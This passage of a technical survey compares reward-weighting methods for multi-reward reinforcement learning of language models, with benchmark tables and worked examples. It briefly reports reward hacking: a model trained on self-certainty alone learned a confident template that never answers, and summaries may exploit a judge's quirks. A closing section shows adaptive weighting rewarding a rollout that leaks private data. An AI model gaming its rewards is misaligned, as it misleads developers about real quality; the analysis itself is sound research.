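The mathematics runs use two rewards of 1 or 0, one for a correct answer and one for a response of at most 4,000 tokens. Liu and colleagues trained three models for 500 steps with 16 rollouts per prompt. In the curves for the smallest model, both GRPO and GDPO reached a nearly perfect length score within about 100 steps, while correctness fell. GDPO then regained more of the lost correctness than GRPO did. After about 400 steps, GDPO's correctness kept improving, but GRPO's began to fall again and its longest responses grew sharply, although its average length reward stayed close to 1. Liu and colleagues call GRPO's deterioration a partial training collapse.

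The table below shows the models' results on AIME, a competition for strong secondary-school students. Each cell gives accuracy, then the share of responses over the limit.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8%, 91.5% | 23.1%, 10.8% | 29.4%, 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4%, 85.6% | 50.2%, 2.1% | 53.1%, 0.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7%, 71.3% | 54.6%, 2.5% | 56.9%, 0.1% |

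Across five benchmarks and three models, GDPO produced fewer overlong responses than GRPO in all fifteen comparisons. It was more accurate in ten, less accurate in four and equally accurate in one. GDPO's advantage is therefore more consistent on length than on accuracy, as expected from the formula. Suppose half of the 16 responses are correct and one is too long. If the two rewards are uncorrelated, length has an effective weight of 19 percent under GRPO and 50 percent under GDPO, so GDPO keeps discouraging long responses even when few remain.

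This doesn't explain why GRPO's accuracy declined. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) points to a general weakness of the shared denominator. When components move in opposite directions, the total barely varies, and dividing by its small standard deviation amplifies noise. Suppose three rollouts score 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 for accuracy and 0.81, 0.5 and 0.2 for brevity. The totals are 1.01, 1.00 and 1.00. GRPO turns the difference of 0.01 into advantages of 1.41, −0.71 and −0.71. Under GDPO, the two sets of normalised scores almost cancel, and no advantage exceeds 0.014 in magnitude before the batch step.

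Accuracy and brevity did compete early in Liu and colleagues' runs, so this may have contributed to the decline. But both of their rewards are pass-or-fail, and if most responses are either correct and long or wrong and short, a response that is both correct and short arguably should get the large advantage that GRPO gives it.

### Lowering the weight of an easy reward

Liu and colleagues then tried to shift the 7-billion-parameter model's training further towards correctness by lowering the weight on length. They also tested a conditional length reward, which a response can earn only if its answer is correct. The table gives average accuracy on the five benchmarks and the share of overlong responses. Before training, the figures were 68.0 and 54.2 percent.

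| Length weight | GRPO | GDPO | GRPO, conditional | GDPO, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 68.3%, 0.9% | 68.8%, 0.2% | 68.3%, 10.7% | 70.4%, 4.9% |
| 0.75 | 67.8%, 1.0% | 68.7%, 0.5% | 70.0%, 14.6% | 70.4%, 12.1% |
| 0.50 | 68.7%, 0.9% | 68.6%, 0.5% | 70.4%, 17.1% | 70.8%, 12.3% |
| 0.25 | 68.8%, 2.1% | 69.3%, 1.6% | 70.6%, 20.2% | 71.2%, 13.8% |

Halving the weight on the ordinary length reward changed almost nothing, and nearly all responses stayed under the limit even at a quarter of the weight. Liu and colleagues explain that a model tends to maximise the easier reward first, whatever its weight.

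With a length weight of w, a response that exceeds the limit always loses w, so exceeding it increases the expected reward only if the extra length raises the chance of a correct answer by more than w. At a weight of 0.5, the chance must rise by more than 50 percentage points. Few problems allow this, so lowering the weight from 1 to 0.5 has little effect. GDPO can increase the penalty further, because each violation counts for more as violations become rare.

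Under the conditional reward, a correct short answer earns 1 + w, a correct long one earns 1, and a wrong one earns nothing. A long answer is therefore worthwhile only if it is more than 1 + w times as likely to be correct as a short one. If short answers solve a hard problem 10 percent of the time, long answers must solve it more than 20 percent of the time to be worthwhile at a weight of 1, and more than 12.5 percent at a weight of 0.25. With the ordinary length reward, they would need more than 35 percent at a weight of 0.25 and could never be worthwhile at a weight of 1. Each reduction in the conditional reward's weight makes long answers worthwhile on more of the hard problems, which fits the steady rise in overlong responses in the last two columns.

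At a weight of 1, only GDPO with the conditional reward beat the untrained model on AIME, scoring 57.7 percent against 55.4. However, 12.3 percent of its AIME responses exceeded the 4,000-token limit, compared with 0.2 percent for GDPO with the ordinary reward. A developer who needs that limit to be firm would be better off with the ordinary reward.

The conditional columns also contain the best evidence that GDPO does more than choose a different coefficient. With a weight of 1, GDPO was as accurate as GRPO with a weight of 0.5 and produced less than a third as many overlong responses. None of GRPO's four weights gave as good a combination of accuracy and length. However, Liu and colleagues give only one figure per setting here, without repeated runs, and many of the differences in accuracy are under a point.

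Length can also be the condition for counting another reward. In *BalCapRL*, Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) trained models to describe images and counted a caption's writing-quality score only if its length was within a set range relative to a reference caption. With an upper limit of three times the reference length and no lower limit, captions had an average length of 80 and scored 39.4 on DCScore, a measure of correctness and completeness. Adding a lower limit of half the reference length raised the average to 313 and DCScore to 54.0, but the captions did much worse in pairwise comparisons of overall quality. Reducing the upper limit to twice the reference length gave a better compromise, with a DCScore of 52.0 and the best pairwise result of the three settings.

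### Adding a third reward

For programming, Liu and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on 24,000 problems. They first used a reward for the share of tests passed and a length reward that was given only if the code passed every test. GDPO passed more tests than GRPO on all four benchmarks, by 1.1 to 3.3 percentage points. They then added a reward for code that runs without errors. With all three rewards, GDPO produced fewer bugs and fewer overlong responses than GRPO on every benchmark, but its pass rates were within 0.7 points of GRPO's.

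GDPO's pass rates fell by 0.2 to 3.3 points when the third reward was added. Under separate normalisation, uncorrelated components with equal weights have equal influence, so adding a third cuts the pass rate's share from a half to a third. Under GRPO, a new component's influence is limited by how much its scores vary. These shares are only a rough guide because the real components are correlated: code that crashes also fails tests. But a developer who adds a minor check under GDPO should still give it a small weight, even if its raw scores hardly vary.

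### Two rewards without labels, and three for captions

Joarder and colleagues more cleanly isolated the effect of normalising rewards before adding them. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems without using reference answers. One reward was the share of the seven rollouts that reached the same answer, plus a small bonus for putting the answer in the required format. The other was self-certainty, which measures how far the model's next-token predictions are from giving every token equal probability. Both had a weight of 0.5. One run normalised each reward before adding them, and the other normalised the sum. The two runs used the same prompts, optimiser and random seeds.

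On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, normalising each reward separately peaked at 73.0 percent and still scored 67.2 percent at step 280. Summing the rewards before normalising peaked at 69.4 percent and fell to 46.5 percent. In that second run, the gradient from self-certainty was 10 to 20 times as large as the gradient from agreement. If the rewards were uncorrelated, that ratio would give agreement an effective weight of at most 1 percent, although its nominal weight was half. Separate normalisation made the two gradients about the same size, with agreement's slightly larger.

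The small remaining influence of agreement may still have helped. When Joarder and colleagues trained on self-certainty alone with the same kind of regulariser, accuracy fell below 1 percent after step 200. The model had learned to repeat a confident template that never reached an answer. However, they ran each configuration only once.

Separate normalisation alone did not keep training stable. Both runs in the comparison also used KL-Cov, which penalises changes to the 2 percent of tokens that contribute most to a loss of variety. Without it, the separately normalised run fell from 56.6 percent at step 240 to 1.1 percent at step 260. Balancing two rewards doesn't help for long if the policy can earn both without solving the problem.

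Ye and colleagues found an even larger effect with three caption rewards: precision, coverage of the reference caption, and writing quality. All three lie between 0 and 1, so a difference in scale is not the obvious explanation. With equal weights and separate normalisation, training raised DCScore from 43.3 to 52.0. When the rewards were summed before normalisation, training lowered it to 38.0, and the average caption length fell from 131 to 96. Ye and colleagues attribute this to GRPO, which can't distinguish rollouts with equal totals. Their length condition may also have contributed, because if every caption in a group is outside the permitted range, all of them get zero for writing quality, and that component can't move the policy back towards the range.

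### CorrGRPO: rescaling the group without rebalancing it

Hu and colleagues keep the weighted sum and change only the number that divides it. Since σ² is the sum of the covariances between all pairs of weighted components, including each with itself, the components with a large spread largely determine its size. Hu and colleagues' method, CorrGRPO, replaces the covariances with correlations, which don't depend on scale:

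$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sqrt{\sum_k \sum_m \rho_{km}} + \epsilon}$$

Here $\rho_{km}$ is the correlation between components k and m within the group, and a component with no spread contributes zero. In the paper's example where one reward supplies 91 percent of the variance, the denominator falls from 3.94 to 2.32, so every advantage becomes 1.7 times as large.

CorrGRPO has the same numerator as GRPO and gives each component the same effective weight. Hu and colleagues prove that the reward gradient from each group keeps its direction and changes only in size. A preference score that supplies 2.3 percent of the variance under GRPO supplies the same share under CorrGRPO. The method changes how much one group counts relative to another, which is a different problem from the one GDPO addresses.

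In practice, CorrGRPO nearly drops the division. If only one component varies, the denominator is 1 and the advantage is $R_i - \mu$, as in Dr. GRPO. If r components vary independently, the denominator is $\sqrt{r}$. A tiny length term that breaks a tie therefore produces tiny advantages, so low-variance components don't dominate as they do under GRPO.

Strong negative correlations create a new risk, because they can shrink the denominator and make the advantages very large. Suppose that half the rollouts are correct but long and the other half wrong but short, with a weight of 1 on correctness and 0.5 on length. The correlation is −1, and the four terms under the square root sum to zero, so the denominator is just the published code's safety constant of 0.001. The totals are 0.25 above and below their mean, so the advantages are about ±250, compared with ±1 under GRPO and ±0.5 under GDPO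 before the batch step. With equal weights, the numerator would also be zero, and so would the advantages. Most of Hu and colleagues' seven programming rewards should rise together, since code must run before it can pass tests, so this case was probably rare in their runs.

Those runs give the only direct comparison with GDPO. The figures are the average share of problems solved on four programming benchmarks:

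| Qwen2.5-Coder model | Before training | GRPO | GDPO | CorrGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 23.84% | 25.96% | 25.95% | 28.05% |
| 1.5B | 32.48% | 35.59% | 35.40% | 36.39% |
| 3B | 41.93% | 43.29% | 43.41% | 45.56% |
| 7B | 47.64% | 47.28% | 48.88% | 51.49% |

GDPO and GRPO scored within 0.2 points of each other for the three smaller models, which tempers Liu and colleagues' results. CorrGRPO scored highest at every model size. On the benchmark whose training problems the models had seen, the largest model solved 55 of the 228 test problems with CorrGRPO and 37 with GDPO. The smallest solved nine with CorrGRPO and eight with GDPO.

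Another experiment by Hu and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much scores vary by chance. They combined the two methods by changing only GDPO's last denominator, a change that multiplies all the advantages in a batch by the same number. Fontana and colleagues showed that AdamW largely cancels this kind of scaling. Yet with the largest model, the combination averaged 48.21 percent, compared with 48.88 for GDPO alone. If two nearly equivalent methods can differ by 0.7 points, CorrGRPO's lead of 1.0 over GDPO on the 1.5-billion-parameter model means little, while its lead of 2.6 on the largest looks more reliable.

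It is less clear that the correlations caused CorrGRPO's gains. DAPO and CISPO, two other variants of GRPO, averaged 50.68 and 50.30 percent with the largest model, closer to CorrGRPO's average than to GDPO's. The most informative comparison would be with GRPO without the division, which CorrGRPO closely resembles.

### What a weight means after separate normalisation

Within one group, GDPO's sum is still a weighted sum of the raw rewards, but the coefficient on component k is $w_k/\sigma_k$. In an ordinary sum, a weight is the price of one point. Under GDPO, it is the price of one standard deviation. The difference is easy to see in the earlier group of four rollouts, where the judge decided almost everything:

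| Component | Nominal weight | Effective weight, summing first | Effective weight, normalising separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate | 0.05 | 0% | 0% |
| Length | 0.05 | 1.7% | 4.9% |
| Preference | 0.30 | 2.3% | 25% |
| Judge | 0.60 | 96% | 70% |

With each reward normalised separately, the preference score counts for about a third as much as the judge, up from a fortieth. This is still less than the half that the coefficients might suggest, because separate normalisation removes only the influence of spread, not the squaring of the weights or the effect of correlations.

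Under GDPO, the value of a raw point varies from group to group, so the ranking of two outputs can depend on the others in their group. Suppose output A scores 0.8 for accuracy and 0.6 for style, and output B scores 0.7 and 0.8. With equal weights, B always has the higher sum. B also wins under GDPO if both components have the same standard deviation in the group. But if the standard deviation is 0.05 for accuracy and 0.20 for style, A is two standard deviations ahead on accuracy and only one behind on style, so A gets the higher advantage. Ye and colleagues prove that GRPO can't distinguish outputs with the same weighted total, and they treat this as a defect. But a developer who adds two rewards has chosen to treat such outputs as equally good. GDPO replaces the developer's trade-off between the rewards with one that depends on which outputs the policy happened to sample.

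For pass-or-fail components, the average effect has a simple form. If groups are large and one ignores the batch step, GDPO's updates increase

$$\sum_k 2 w_k \arcsin\sqrt{p_k}$$

for each prompt, where $p_k$ is the policy's pass rate on component k. An ordinary weighted sum values every percentage point equally. Here, raising a pass rate from 98 to 99 percent is worth about four times as much as raising it from 50 to 51. A nearly saturated check can therefore keep a large influence, and the noise in its rare failures comes with it.

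Separate normalisation is a good choice when rewards differ in spread only because of how they are measured, as with self-certainty and agreement, but a poor one when the differences carry information. A designer may have scored correctness from −3 to 3 and format from 0 to 1 because correctness matters more, and GDPO removes that difference in scale. If a preference model gives four pictures nearly the same score, they may in fact be equally good, but GDPO stretches the small differences between their scores to the same size as a judge's large ones.

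Setting the weights to 6 and 1 would restore the intended priority in the first case. It wouldn't help in the second, because GDPO would apply the same weight in groups where a component's differences matter and in groups where they are negligible. Dividing each component by a single spread, measured once over many prompts, would put the rewards on a common scale without losing that distinction. The developer would then have to accept that a component has little influence wherever the outputs hardly differ on it.

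## Rewards that saturate at different times: changing the weights during training

Policies learn some reward components much faster than others, so weights that suit the start of training may not suit the end. In a small experiment, a half-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on 100 grade-school mathematics problems, with eight rollouts per problem. Rewarding only the use of the requested answer tags raised the share of correctly formatted outputs from 0.438 to 0.967 in 20 steps, while rewarding only accuracy raised accuracy from 0.377 to 0.498 in 100 steps.

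Training on either reward alone also reduced performance on the other. Format training cut accuracy from 0.228 to 0.025, on a stricter measure that reads only the last number in the output. Accuracy training cut correct formatting from 0.390 to 0.062. A third run combined the rewards, with a weight of 0.7 on accuracy and 0.3 on format. Correct formatting rose from 0.390 to 0.838, and accuracy on the stricter measure rose from 0.258 to 0.325, almost as high as with accuracy training alone (0.335). The experimenter had expected the easier format reward to suppress the accuracy reward. This is weak evidence because there was only one run per reward, on a very small model, but fixed weights evidently can work for components that the policy learns at different speeds.

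A plain sum already reduces the influence of a pass-or-fail component as it saturates, because the component's spread shrinks. If spreads within groups matched those implied by the overall pass rates and the two rewards were uncorrelated, format's effective weight in the combined run fell from about 16 percent to 9 percent with the coefficients unchanged. This reduction does not occur in groups where every response receives the same accuracy reward. Separate normalisation, as in GDPO, removes the automatic reduction, which is the main argument for changing weights during training.

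### Ties and near-ties

Suppose that seven of eight rollouts pass a check and one fails. The group's average is 0.875 and its standard deviation 0.331, so after separate normalisation the failure gets −2.65 and each pass gets +0.38. These values are the same whether the policy passes the check 60 percent of the time or 99.9 percent. The pass rate only affects how often such a group occurs:

| Pass rate | Groups of eight with both a pass and a failure |
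|---|---|
| 50% | 99.2% |
| 90% | 57% |
| 95% | 34% |
| 99% | 7.7% |
| 99.9% | 0.8% |

At a pass rate of 99 percent, the other 92.3 percent of groups tie exactly and the check contributes nothing to them. (These figures assume that failures are independent.)

A saturated continuous score can still produce a full-sized signal in every group, however small the differences between rollouts, because continuous scores almost never tie exactly. If seven rollouts score 0.999 and one scores 0.998, the advantages are again +0.38 and −2.65.

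This explains why two papers seem to contradict each other about saturated rewards under GDPO. *JudgePanel* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) claims that a saturated component's contribution vanishes. *SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026) claims that each of n components keeps a 1/n share of the update even after it saturates. *JudgePanel* defines saturation as an average squared advantage close to zero. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that this average equals the fraction of groups in which the component varies. The average is therefore 0.077 for the check with a 99 percent pass rate, but 1 for a continuous score that never ties.

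So the vanishing claim is right for rewards that tie exactly, and the 1/n claim for rewards that nearly tie. Both apply to a pass-or-fail check, because its rewards tie exactly in some groups and not in others. When the 99 percent check is combined with an uncorrelated component that has equal weight and varies in every group, the check accounts for half the variance in the groups that contain a failure, but only about 7 percent over the whole batch.

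### SAW: weights from relative spread

SAW (Stage-Aware Dynamic Weighting), which He and colleagues published in June 2026, recalculates the weights at every step from the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean:

$$\mathrm{CV}_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\mu_k}, \qquad \omega_k = \frac{\mathrm{CV}_k}{\sum_l \mathrm{CV}_l}$$

SAW computes the mean and standard deviation over every rollout in the batch, not within one group. With GRPO, it multiplies the raw rewards by the weights before summing them. With GDPO, it first multiplies the weights by the number of components to keep the total at its usual size, then applies them to the separately normalised rewards. If all the coefficients are close to zero, SAW returns to equal weights.

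The following four rollouts are similar to an example in the paper. One component is nearly saturated, and the policy has only begun to earn the other. For simplicity, the batch contains only this group.

| Rollout | Saturated score | New score | GDPO | GDPO with SAW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.30 | +0.32 | +3.33 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0 | +0.84 | −1.07 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0 | −0.58 | −1.13 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 0 | −0.58 | −1.13 |

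GDPO ranks rollout 2 first because it scales a difference of 0.05 on the saturated score up to 1.41 standard deviations. The coefficient of variation is 0.037 for the saturated score and 1.73 for the new one, so SAW gives 98 percent of the weight to the new score and ranks rollout 1 first. SAW's ranking is better if the 0.30 reflects real quality and the 0.05 is noise. But the formula gives the same weights if the 0.30 came from a faulty scorer, and SAW then amplifies the error.

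He et al. tested SAW on the tool-calling task from the GDPO experiments, with the same two rewards, and on summarising Reddit posts. In the tool-calling runs, correctness levelled off around step 25 to 30, while format stayed near zero until then and rose afterwards. This order is the reverse of that in the small mathematics experiment, probably because correctness ranges over six points and format over one, so correctness dominated the sum until responses began to tie on it.

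The comparison includes a method that sets weights from the gradients of the separate rewards. Tool-calling figures are percentages on version 4 of the Berkeley leaderboard, which are not comparable with the earlier GDPO results, and summary scores are out of 10:

| Training | Tool calling, 1.5B | Tool calling, 3B | Summary quality | Summary conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.25 | 34.57 | 7.34 | 7.35 |
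| GRPO | 32.55 | 36.27 | 8.71 | 9.49 |
| GRPO, gradient weights | 33.41 | 35.60 | 9.11 | 9.64 |
| GRPO, SAW | 33.53 | 36.35 | 9.15 | 9.65 |
| GDPO | 33.82 | 35.58 | 9.10 | 9.70 |
| GDPO, gradient weights | 33.93 | 36.43 | 9.17 | 9.77 |
| GDPO, SAW | 34.02 | 36.62 | 9.35 | 9.72 |

SAW improved overall tool-calling accuracy in all four comparisons with fixed weights, by 0.08 to 1.04 points. He and colleagues averaged four evaluations of each model but report no repeated training runs, so gains of this size could be due to chance. Their claim that SAW alone closes most of the gap between GRPO and GDPO holds only for the smaller model, where it closed about three quarters of the gap. For the larger model, GDPO scored below GRPO.

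SAW lengthened each training step by less than 3 percent, whereas the gradient method, which needs an extra pass through the model for each reward, lengthened it by 159 to 189 percent. SAW's overall accuracy was at least as good as the gradient method's in every case.

The summaries improved more, and on both scores. He and colleagues say both rewards were still being learned throughout training, although conciseness ended above 9.6 out of 10. Quality, which had more room to rise, gained more from SAW than conciseness did. However, the same Gemini model scored the summaries during training and in the final evaluation, so the higher scores could reflect better summaries or better exploitation of quirks in its scoring.

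None of the experiments used fixed but unequal weights. In the tool-calling task, a constant higher weight on format might have produced the same gain, in which case the benefit would come from the average weights rather than from changing them.

### How the coefficient of variation can mislead

Adding a constant to a reward leaves every advantage unchanged but changes SAW's weights. For example, a score from 1 to 5 with an average of 4 and a standard deviation of 1 has a coefficient of variation of 0.25. Renumbering the same scale from 0 to 4 raises the coefficient to 0.33.

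He and colleagues acknowledge this. For rewards that can be zero or negative, they subtract the lowest possible value, so that correctness runs from 0 to 6 instead of −3 to 3. They argue that the shift preserves the order of the coefficients and that only the order matters for SAW. But SAW's weights depend on the ratios between the coefficients, and a shift can change even the order. For example, a component with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.2 has a higher coefficient than one with mean 0.6 and standard deviation 0.18, but adding 1 to the first component's scores makes its coefficient the lower of the two.

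For learned reward models without known bounds, they suggest subtracting the lowest score in the batch, but this would make the weights very sensitive to outliers. If 2,048 scores have a mean of 0.75, a standard deviation of 0.03 and a minimum of 0.70, the coefficient of variation after subtraction is 0.6. Adding one failed rollout that scores 0 lowers it to about 0.046, and the component loses most of its weight.

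A reward can also vary across the batch without varying within any group. If a policy always passes a check on half the prompts and always fails it on the other half, the coefficient is 1, but all responses in each group get the same score on the check, so it provides no training signal. He et al. chose batch statistics because they are more stable, and list weights for individual groups as future work.

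SAW has a further problem only in its GRPO version, where the weight multiplies a raw reward whose influence already depends on its spread. The weighted spread is therefore proportional to $\sigma_k^2/\mu_k$. If two components have the same mean but one has five times the spread of the other, their weighted spreads differ by a factor of 25 and their weighted variances by a factor of 625. SAW corrects for a component that has become less variable than it was, but it makes differences in scale worse, which is a reason to use it with GDPO.

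### SA-MRPO: weights from remaining headroom

Wang and colleagues proposed SA-MRPO (Saturation Aware Advantage Reweighting for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization) in August 2026. It measures how far each component's batch average has risen between its lowest and highest possible values:

$$s_k = \frac{\bar r_k - r_k^{\min}}{r_k^{\max} - r_k^{\min}}, \qquad \tilde w_k = w_k\,(1 - s_k)^{\gamma}$$

SA-MRPO is GDPO with $\tilde w_k$ in place of the fixed weights. It applies these weights after normalising each reward, because normalising a weighted reward would cancel its weight. With γ = 0, the weights stay at their nominal values, and a larger γ discounts saturated components more heavily. Adding a constant to a reward shifts its bounds and average equally, so its weight stays the same.

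Suppose that format averages 0.98 and correctness 0.40, with equal nominal weights. At γ = 0.25 format counts for 43 percent as much as correctness, and at γ = 0.75 for 8 percent. The discount can reverse the sign of a rollout's advantage. Wang and colleagues derive the exponent at which this happens for a rollout that does well on the saturated component and badly on the other:

$$\gamma^{\star} = \frac{\ln \chi}{\ln\big((1-s_2)/(1-s_1)\big)}$$

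Here component 1 is the more saturated one, and χ is the ratio of the size of its weighted advantage to the size of component 2's. If χ is 1.5, an exponent of 0.12 is enough to reverse the sign in this example.

In the main mathematics experiments, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen models with 3 and 7 billion parameters using rewards for correctness and length, and in some runs also for format. SA-MRPO was more accurate than GDPO in 12 of 15 comparisons. The largest gain was on the AIME competition problems, where the 7-billion-parameter model scored 16.5 percent with SA-MRPO and 11.5 percent with GDPO. The 2024 AIME has only 30 problems, so that gain amounts to one and a half problems, and each setting had a single training run. SA-MRPO's responses exceeded the length limit more often than GDPO's in 10 comparisons, but never more than 1.7 percent of the time.

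Results on programming were similar. With rewards for passing tests and for running without errors, SA-MRPO passed more tests than GDPO on three of four benchmarks, by 0.6 to 2.3 points. It also produced more programs with errors on three of the four.

An ablation on the 3-billion-parameter model varied only the exponent γ. Average accuracy on five benchmarks was 26.4 percent at γ = 0, 27.5 percent at 0.25, 28.0 percent at 0.5, 27.8 percent at 0.75 and 27.6 percent at 1. Any discount seems to help a little, but with one run per setting, the differences among the non-zero exponents can't be distinguished from noise.

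### A better optimiser or a different trade-off

Wang and colleagues also compared SA-MRPO with their own implementation of SAW's GDPO version. The policy was a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model that already reasoned at length, and the length reward began to fall once an answer passed 1,024 tokens. SA-MRPO with γ = 0.75 averaged 49.9 percent on four benchmarks, compared with 47.4 percent for SAW and 42.6 percent for GDPO. SA-MRPO and SAW both used about 855 tokens per answer, while GDPO used 487.

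The untrained model scored 47.8 percent, using 2,212 tokens. Training therefore mostly shortened the answers, and on AIME it reduced accuracy from 50.0 to 28.3 percent even with SA-MRPO. SA-MRPO's 2.5-point lead over SAW comes from two training runs of SA-MRPO and three of SAW, whose scores varied by about two points, so the lead could easily be due to chance.

The rewards on the training task are better evidence, with three runs for each method. The last column, which adds the two averages, is not in the paper:

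| Method | Correctness | Length reward | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.327 | 0.419 | 0.746 |
| GDPO | 0.448 | 0.997 | 1.445 |
| SAW | 0.510 | 0.927 | 1.437 |
| SA-MRPO, γ = 0.25 | 0.476 | 0.986 | 1.462 |
| SA-MRPO, γ = 0.5 | 0.485 | 0.966 | 1.451 |
| SA-MRPO, γ = 0.75 | 0.533 | 0.923 | 1.456 |
| SA-MRPO, γ = 1 | 0.540 | 0.899 | 1.439 |

With the exponent γ set to 0.75, SAW-MRPO's counterpart comparison favored SA-MRPO, which beat SAW on correctness by 0.023, well outside the variation between runs, with almost the same length reward. At γ = 0.25 and 0.5 it scored lower than SAW on correctness, so its advantage depends on the choice of γ, and SAW has no such setting to tune.

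However, the sums of the two rewards barely differ. If a developer valued both equally, GDPO would be nearly as good as SA-MRPO and slightly better than SAW. The adaptive methods gained correctness but lost some of the length reward, a trade-off most developers would probably welcome. By contrast, SAW's summaries improved on both scores.

Each method's trade-off follows from its formula. Suppose a pass-or-fail component has the same pass rate p on every prompt, and groups are large. GDPO's push to increase p is then proportional to $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. SAW multiplies this push by the coefficient of variation, $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$, which gives $1/p$, the slope of the logarithm of p. SAW with GDPO therefore behaves as though it maximises the sum of the logarithms of the pass rates. For SA-MRPO, the push is proportional to $(1-p)^{\gamma - 1/2}/\sqrt{p}$.

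This table compares raising format from 98 to 99 percent with raising correctness from 50 to 51 percent, at equal nominal weights:

| Method | Value of the format gain relative to the correctness gain |
|---|---|
| Plain sum without division | 1 |
| GDPO | 4.1 |
| SAW with GDPO | 0.5 |
| SA-MRPO, γ = 0.25 | 1.7 |
| SA-MRPO, γ = 0.5 | 0.7 |
| SA-MRPO, γ = 0.75 | 0.3 |
| SA-MRPO, γ = 1 | 0.1 |

An exponent below one half weakens, but does not remove, GDPO's tendency to emphasize the last few failures most. With an exponent above one half, further progress on a component counts for less and less as the component nears perfection. SAW differs most from SA-MRPO at low pass rates. A component that succeeds 1 percent of the time has a coefficient of variation ten times that of one that succeeds half the time, whereas SA-MRPO never raises a component above its nominal weight.

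On the rewards in the table of results, SA-MRPO with γ = 0.75 would give length about 90 percent of the weight of correctness at the start of training and 26 percent at the end. A simple control, training GDPO with a fixed length weight of 0.26, would separate the effect of lowering the weight from the effect of changing it during training. Wang and colleagues don't report such a run. Liu and colleagues found that cutting GDPO's length weight to a quarter had little effect, but their length reward was pass-or-fail with a limit of 4,000 tokens.

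### Noise in a saturated reward

Random scoring errors can make a saturated component look unsaturated. Wang and colleagues tested this by setting the length reward to zero for a random share of responses. If the true average is 0.95 and 30 percent of the scores become zero, the measured average falls to 0.665. SA-MRPO with γ = 0.75 then gives the component about four times as much weight as it would without the errors, and SAW also gives it more weight.

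SAW and SA-MRPO nevertheless both lost less than GDPO, though these results come from single runs. With 30 percent of scores corrupted, correctness fell by 5.9 points under GDPO, 2.3 under SAW and 2.1 under SA-MRPO with γ = 0.75. These losses come out of a training gain of about 10 to 12 points. GDPO gives the noisy component its full weight whatever its average, so reducing that weight helps even when part of the reduction has been lost. With 10 percent corrupted, no method lost more than 0.4 points.

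Wang and colleagues also note that a component's distance from its maximum score can be larger than its room to improve. If the best possible policy reaches only 60 percent on some component, SA-MRPO still treats the remaining 40 percent as room to improve.

### Weights from targets and from progress

Qian and colleagues measure each component against a target set in advance. They trained a 14-billion-parameter judge model to write out a panel discussion before giving its verdict, and rewarded it for a correct verdict, the quality of the discussion, holding a discussion only when it helps, and format. Every five steps, a component below its target gains weight in proportion to the gap, and a component above its target loses weight at one-fifth the rate for the same gap. Each weight has an upper and a lower bound.

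With GDPO, changing the weights during training raised accuracy from 89.7 to 91.3 percent on RewardBench and from 85.0 to 87.5 percent on RM-Bench, two benchmarks that test how well a model judges responses. With GRPO, accuracy rose by 2.5 points on RewardBench and 1.7 points on RM-Bench.

The paper's explanation is less convincing than its results. Qian and colleagues argue that fixed weights waste whatever weight is on a component that has stopped contributing. But GDPO's last step divides by the standard deviation of the sums, which automatically scales up the remaining components to make up the whole update. The rule also takes little weight from a mastered component. Format, which has a target of 0.99, would lose only about 7 percent of its weight in 500 steps even at a perfect score.

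The weights change mainly because components that stay below target gain weight until they reach their upper bounds. If the verdict and discussion rewards both stay 0.2 below target, their weights double in about 50 steps, from 5 and 2 to 10 and 4, so the ratio between them stays the same. The lasting effect is that format counts for about half as much relative to the others, which a developer could also achieve with fixed weights. Removing the format reward lowered accuracy by about 2 points on each test, so a reward that saturates by step 50 can still be worth including.

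*SPARD* (Zhi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) instead increases the weight of whichever components are currently improving, after subtracting a small penalty for variable scores, and limits how far the weights can move at each update. A hard component where the policy makes no progress would therefore lose weight relative to the rest, whereas SA-MRPO and the target rule would favour it. This avoids spending effort on rewards that the policy cannot yet learn, but it could also neglect a reward that is slow to start improving, such as the format reward in the tool-calling runs.

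The method is also slow to shift weight away from a mastered component. Once a component's score levels off, its measured progress is zero and its weight stops rising. But it keeps the weight it gained earlier, and its share of the total weight falls only while other components are still improving.

Zhi and colleagues used changing weights on eight scores from a DeepSeek-R1 judge for general conversation, and also gave more weight to categories of prompts that produced varied scores. Compared with equal fixed weights, the average over seven benchmarks rose from 48.5 to 50.0 for one Qwen model and from 62.2 to 63.7 for another. In an ablation on five of the benchmarks, switching off only the changing reward weights lowered the score by 0.8 points for one model and 0.3 for the other, so part of the gain came from reweighting the prompts.

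### When the rare failure is the important one

In all of these methods, a high average score reduces a component's influence, or at least doesn't increase it. That is reasonable for format but wrong for some safety checks, where the developer may want to eliminate even one failure in a thousand.

Suppose that a policy avoids leaking private data 99.9 percent of the time and answers correctly half the time, with equal nominal weights. In one group of eight, four rollouts are correct, and one of those four leaks data. These are the leaking rollout's advantages, before the batch step for the last three methods:

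| Method | Advantage of the correct answer that leaks |
|---|---|
| GRPO | −0.77 |
| GDPO | −1.65 |
| SAW with GDPO | +1.78 |
| SA-MRPO, γ = 0.75 | +0.58 |

GRPO and GDPO discourage the leak. SAW and SA-MRPO reward the rollout for its correct answer and almost ignore the leak. This group may contain the clearest evidence about leaks in hundreds of prompts, and the adaptive weight discards most of it. But if the leak detector makes random errors about as often as real leaks occur, the large penalties under GDPO would mostly fall on answers that leaked nothing.

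He and colleagues let developers multiply SAW's weights by fixed priorities, and SA-MRPO has nominal weights for the same purpose. The safety check would need a priority of about 12 under SAW and 40 under SA-MRPO to make the leaking rollout's advantage negative here. These priorities would have to keep rising as leaks became rarer, so no fixed priority is safe for the whole of training. Wang and colleagues state that their method isn't guaranteed to preserve objectives that the policy has already mastered.

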